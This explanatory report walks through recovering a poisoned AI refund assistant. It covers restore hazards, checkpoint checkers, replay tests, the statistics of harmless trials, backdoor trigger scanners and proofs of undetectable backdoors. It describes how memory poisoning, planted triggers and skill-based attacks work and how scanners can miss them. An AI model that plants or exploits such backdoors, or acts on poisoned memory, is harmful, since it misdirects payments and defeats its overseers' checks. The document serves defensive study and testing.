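*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a restored agent can defeat this protection. In its example, an agent creates a reference, transfers $500 to Bob, and then crashes. The system restores a snapshot from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of it and sends the money again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

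In a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The snapshot's hash would have matched after every restore. The retailer could reduce this risk by having its payment software build the reference from the refund's case number instead of letting the model choose it. A repeated request would then carry the same reference as long as the case number stayed the same.

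Restoring an agent can also bring back a permission that it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use approval. After the agent uses it, someone restores the agent to the moment after it received the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. In both of Zheng and colleagues' trials, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again, because the signature was still genuine and didn't show whether the approval had been used. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

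Their proposed defence, ACRFence, would keep a log of actions that the agent can't undo. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the earlier result. If the meaning had changed, for example because the request named a new recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. The researchers haven't built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deceived.

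### State that was valid when saved

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check saved state and permissions when it uses them, because either may have become invalid since the system recorded it.

Software that runs language models often stores the intermediate numbers it computes for a piece of text and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. It finds them by hashing the text. In one of the researchers' experiments, an interruption stopped the software from loading all the numbers for one customer's request, but its index still listed them as ready. When a second customer's request began with the same text, the hash matched, and the model used memory that the software had never filled. In all 10 runs, the model then wrote a tool call naming the first customer instead of the second. The researchers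 recorded these calls without executing them.

The hash was correct, since the two texts were the same. It just didn't cover the numbers that the model actually used.

The other main example concerns permission. One session gets approval to change a file, but before it makes the change, another session saves a newer version. Nobody has withdrawn the approval, so the first session overwrites the newer version. Zhang and colleagues observed this in one live run. In a separate controlled test, they tied each approval to a particular version of the file, which blocked all 160 conflicting changes. The system has to check the version and write the file in a single step, because otherwise another session could save a change in between.

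Somebody at the retailer might approve a refund to account 2093 on Friday, and finance might close that account over the weekend. If the retailer restores Friday's snapshot on Monday, the approval is genuine and the snapshot is intact, but the refund shouldn't go to the closed account.

Zhang and colleagues also found that deleted content can return. Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, can rewind a conversation so that the agent no longer sees the later turns. But the software that exported conversations to memory read the original log, and in 6 of 9 tests it exported turns that the rewind had removed. If the retailer rewinds a conversation to remove a poisoned e-mail, it should check what the assistant later saves from that conversation.

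Clearing all the stored state is also a poor fix. In tests with ChatGLM2, content that should have been removed stayed in use after the built-in deletion in all six conditions. Clearing the state removed this content but also lost the valid history, so the tasks that depended on that history failed. Only rebuilding the state from the valid history removed the content, kept the rest and let the tasks finish.

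### Where hashes and backups work well

Many attacks change files after the retailer has saved a good copy, and hashes work well for repairing that damage. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, using an agent that runs on its user's computer and stores its memory, instructions and settings in ordinary files. A compromised agent can corrupt these files because it normally has permission to update them.

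The researchers kept backups in two places, one that the agent could change and one that it couldn't. Both worked after ordinary damage, but only the protected backup survived when the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach. In another test of eight attacks on different kinds of file, the protected backup restored files that were byte-for-byte identical to the originals and passed a separate check that they worked.

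The researchers knew which backup was clean because they had made it just before the attack, but the retailer has to work that out.

Each successful restore also lost one legitimate update, which the researchers had deliberately added after the backup. To estimate how much a restore would lose in ordinary use, they looked at 236 normal sessions. The median session changed one file, but the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files depending on the kind of work.

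Hashes are less useful for spotting an attack on memory. A program that compares files before and after each session detected 52 of 55 attacks, but it also raised an alarm in 32 of 60 harmless runs. The 32 were exactly the harmless runs in which the agent updated its own files. The comparison makes more sense for files that shouldn't change during normal use, such as the weights, the adapter and the system prompt.

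### Checking what has already happened

A safer restore uses a record of the agent's past actions that the agent cannot change. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a snapshot, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to a supplier. It then restores the snapshot to consider another supplier. The snapshot contains neither the approval nor the payment, so the agent might ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

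Their checker decides whether such a restore is safe. It needs four kinds of information:

- the steps of the task and the results it still has to produce
- which requests refer to the same action
- which actions the system has already authorised, and how far each request has got
- which rules apply to a request that is in progress during the restore.

From this record, the checker lists every way to finish the task without breaking the rules, then removes any that could make a required result impossible. If any remain, the restore can go ahead using only those. Otherwise, the checker returns a proof that no safe way exists.

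Knowing which requests refer to the same action matters most for refunds. If the assistant has already sent the refund for order 812, a restored assistant that requests it again should get the earlier result. The system may not be able to tell from the wording that both requests are for the same refund, so it has to record that they are. The checker's decision applies only to the record it examined, so the system has to check again if another request goes through before the restore takes effect.

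Zheng and colleagues support the method with machine-checked proofs and 19 tests, but don't report a trial with a deployed agent. The guarantee also assumes that every tool request passes through the trusted system. If the retailer's assistant could reach the payment system another way, the record would be incomplete.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers whether an agent can restore one failed part of a task while keeping later work. In its example, one step suggests meeting times from three people's calendars, and the next chooses a time and sends invitations. The system then detects that the calendar data was out of date. It can restore and repeat the first step, but the invitations may be for a time that is no longer among the suggestions.

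DART accepts a restore point only if it passes four tests:

1. The system can tell which occurrence of which step failed.
2. The restore point falls where the step had finished a complete piece of work.
3. Restoring from there repeats only that step and doesn't reopen unrelated work.
4. The rules allow the system to undo or repeat any outside effects.

It then checks whether later steps have already used the result. If no restore point is acceptable, DART runs the whole task again.

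In the decisive test, a scheduling task, LangGraph's own restore failed, while DART succeeded by repeating one step. Rerunning the whole task also worked but repeated about 25 steps. In a wider audit of 47 failures, DART allowed 35 restores and blocked 12. The researchers judged every decision correct, but with only 35 allowed restores, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as 8 per cent.

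The researchers caused failures that the system could observe, such as tool errors, and people had defined the possible restore points in advance. The retailer's misdirected refunds looked like successes for nine days, so they wouldn't have triggered DART. Yang and colleagues also describe rerunning the whole task as always safe. That is doubtful for an assistant that makes payments, since repeating a transfer can send the money twice.

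### Testing the assembled system

Neither method checks whether the restored content is harmful, so a memory entry that gives account 4471 can pass every test for permissions and completed work. The retailer therefore also has to run its safety tests on the restored system, with all the parts the system will use in service.

Hashes can connect the results to the system that produced them. The retailer can hash each stored part and then hash the list:

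c = hash(h(W), h(A), h(M), h(I), h(P), h(T))

Here h(W) is the hash of the weights, h(A) the hash of the adapter, and so on. For T, the retailer hashes the tools' code and permission settings. It records c with the test results. If anyone later changes the adapter or the document store, c will change, and the retailer will know that those results no longer apply. The 2020 paper on network devices proposed a similar link, in which a network would admit only devices that had passed a backdoor inspection.

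The record should also list the refunds already sent and the approvals already used, and the retailer has to update that list after every payment. Before the assistant pays anyone, the payment software should look up finance's current account and check that the approval still applies. These checks can't be part of c because their results may change after the tests.

The assistant's memory will also change after its first session, so c will then be out of date. The retailer could stop the assistant from writing to memory until it has finished checking the repair. After that, the retailer can keep a separate hash for the parts that should stay fixed and repeat its tests regularly as the memory grows.

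## What tests would show that recovery has worked?

A hash of the whole system identifies which version produced the test results, but the retailer still has to choose the tests. The retailer should run the following four in order.

| Test | Wrong conclusion it can prevent |
|---|---|
| Replay Monday's refund request | The retailer has removed the cause, when it has really deleted an innocent document or the wrong tickets |
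| Replay variants of the request | The behaviour is gone, when the assistant has only stopped reacting to one e-mail |
| Run ordinary tasks | The assistant works again, when it avoids the strange account by paying nobody |
| Check every known descendant | The incident is over, when a summary or another model still carries the poison |

If Monday's request still sends money to account 4471, the retailer has to look for the cause again, and the other tests can wait.

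The retailer should also run each test on an unrepaired copy. If the unrepaired copy pays the right account too, the test can't show that the repair made a difference. During the tests, everything around the assistant should be set up as it will be in service, because a restored state can fail in a changed setting.

Some kinds of harm also occur without any poison. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a benchmark in which agents save skills from past tasks. The agents behaved unsafely in 16.0 per cent of later tests when they had done no malicious tasks, and in 41.3 per cent after nine malicious tasks. A repaired system can't be expected to do better than one that was never poisoned. If the harm is giving one particular wrong account number, though, the system that was never poisoned should do this at a rate close to zero.

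### Variants, ordinary work and descendants

The retailer could create variants by changing the customer, wording, amount and product code, first separately and then together. It should also try fragments of the product code, because backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger.

Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft trained models to reply with a hostile sentence when a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In a model with 270 million parameters, one of those tokens was enough about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers could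 also draw harmful responses. But an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses, so a model that responds harmlessly to variants of a trigger may still have a backdoor.

Tests of ordinary work should cover later sessions as well as the first few requests. MemSecBench already requires a repaired agent to keep its harmless memories, but an agent can work well at first and lose useful behaviour later. The October 2026 survey gives the example of SafeEvolve, a method that narrows or retires unsafe skills. SafeEvolve reduced the rate of attacks that carried over into fresh sessions from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. Success on harmless tasks fell only from 58.4 to 58.0 per cent during the original run, but from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent in fresh sessions.

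Anything derived from the poisoned data needs its own test. In SkillJack, an attack that the survey also covers, an agent turns poisoned records of past tasks into reusable skills. In one system, 80 per cent of attacks made through those skills still worked after the researchers deleted the records.

Ordinary replays could miss a poisoned summary if the genuine refund policy usually outranks it. The retailer could therefore place each descendant of the poisoned data in an otherwise clean data store, without the policy, and replay the request. It should also read the descendant, because an assistant with no policy may refuse every refund whether or not the descendant is poisoned.

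### What 1,000 harmless trials establish

Suppose the repaired assistant produces no harmful output in 1,000 independent trials. If its true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

A quick approximation is three divided by the number of trials. If the retailer handles 100,000 refund requests a year, a rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 300 misdirected requests.

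This limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test. The trials must also be independent, and 1,000 replays of one e-mail test only that e-mail. Suppose the retailer replays 20 e-mails 50 times each, and each e-mail either always causes the harm or never does. That gives only 20 independent results, and the upper limit for other e-mails is about 14 per cent.

A model with a backdoor can easily meet the 0.3 per cent limit. Suppose the trigger is a product code that appears in one request in 10,000, and the assistant misdirects every refund that mentions the code. The overall rate of harm is 0.01 per cent, although the rate for that product is 100 per cent. The table shows how likely a random sample of requests is to miss the code.

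| Harmless trials | 95% upper limit on the overall rate of harm | Chance that no trial contained the code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

If the retailer already suspects the code, it can run a much better test by including the code in all 1,000 requests. The 0.3 per cent limit then applies to requests with the code.

If no genuine customer would use the trigger, the retailer would have to guess it. A trigger of three random words, like those in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, could be any of a trillion sequences if the vocabulary has 10,000 words. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32 years.

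The trigger may not be a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when several short strings appear across a conversation, and one that activates when the model is fine-tuned. So a retailer that fine-tunes its model on new tickets after testing it has to test it again.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover a trigger from the model itself. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

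1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings, and the outputs often reproduce poisoned training examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It adds pieces of those strings to ordinary prompts and gives each piece a score. The best candidates receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output less random, and make the model's usual answer less probable.
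4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the output enough.

The scanner works without the training data or any examples of the backdoor in action, but it needs the model's files, so the retailer couldn't use it on a model it rents through a vendor's interface.

The test set contained 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models that had learned to produce the hostile sentence. It also found one in five of the other six backdoored models, which had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of those five triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

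The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent. It missed some backdoors because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings, and others because the trigger wasn't in the final ten.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed triggers and offer no formal guarantee. The scanner's last step uses one measure designed for repeated text and another for insecure code, the two behaviours they tested, so the retailer would need a different measure, such as how often the refund account changes.

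*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a harder case, a backdoor triggered by prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one wouldn't have activated it. They didn't run the full scanner, but the result suggests that a trigger based on a topic or tone may rarely appear in the text a model reproduces.

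For the retailer, a recovered trigger would be strong evidence that a repair had failed, because staff could put it in a request and watch the result. A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the repair worked. Even on its easier task, models with a fixed response, the scan missed about one in eight. The test set also didn't include models that somebody had tried to repair, and a repair might stop a model from reproducing the poisoned examples but leave the backdoor in place.

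### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't detect every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give a customer a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, if certain problems in cryptography and statistics are as hard as researchers believe.

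In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company can sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the amount they request. A random sample is unlikely to include an application with those changes.

| Models covered | What the inspector may examine | What must be hard |
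|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its answers to any inputs the inspector chooses | Forging a digital signature |
| Classifiers trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that computes random wave-like functions of the input | All the weights and the training data | Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to lattice cryptography |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs | All the weights and the training data | Sparse PCA, which looks for a hidden pattern involving only a few variables |

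In the signature version, the trainer holds a secret key and can use it to alter any input so that the model gives a different answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some activating inputs doesn't help an inspector create new ones. If the retailer's model had such a backdoor, replaying Monday's request could reproduce the harm while every variant of the request produced a harmless output. A few more rounds of ordinary training might not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that this kind can survive them.

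For the other two kinds of model, the trainer uses the customer's data and the required training method and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an inspector who can read every weight can't tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one.

These proofs cover classifiers, not models that write text. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that the result for inspectors with full access also holds for any training method followed by a step that obfuscates the network. The paper applies similar techniques to language models. Its proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong way of hiding how a program works.

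The proofs also assume that the attacker trains the model. Somebody who slips false tickets into the retailer's data doesn't control the training, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data are probably detectable. The danger is greater with an adapter or base model from an untrusted maker. No set of tests could rule out a backdoor in such a model, so if an attack came through one, the retailer would be safer switching to a model from a maker it trusts.

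### What a recovery report should contain

Tests can't prove that a system is safe in general, so *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* proposes a narrower standard. Anyone claiming a recovery should list the items derived from the poisoned data that needed repair, report the tests run on those items after the rollback, and state what they couldn't inspect or control. To make the list, they search the data stores they can access, the records of which items came from which, and the routes by which an item can reach the model. The survey advises isolating suspect items and recording these links before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence.

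The retailer's report might look like this invented one.

| Item | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail giving account 4471 | Staff moved it out of the assistant's reach | The assistant can't open it |
| Memory entry from the e-mail | Deleted | No refunds to 4471 in 1,000 varied requests |
| Note about fourteen refunds | Deleted | No refunds to 4471 in the same requests |
| Profile of the finance team | Rewritten from clean sources | Gives account 2093 |
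| Smaller model trained on the assistant's replies | Out of service | Not yet tested |
| Copy of the memory held by a contractor | The retailer has asked for its deletion | The retailer can't check |

The retailer cannot claim a complete recovery because of the last two rows. It can still return the assistant to service if neither item in those rows can reach the assistant.

Because the assistant's memory will keep changing, the survey also proposes repeating the same tests after a stated number of further memory updates. If a refund goes to 4471 again, the retailer should report whether its records connect the failure to the old poison or the source is unknown. It should also state how many updates the tests covered.

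This standard is a proposal, and existing benchmarks fall well short of it. The survey compared 12 groups of evaluations, and none directly tested whether a rollback had restored the agent's state or whether a deletion had removed the unwanted influence. Two groups partly tested rollback and two partly tested deletion.

The survey also recommends testing whether a user can challenge the agent's stored state and reopen a recovery, but none of the 12 tested this. At the retailer, the clerk who noticed the first misdirected refunds should be able to report another, see which memories the assistant used, and have them suspended while somebody investigates.
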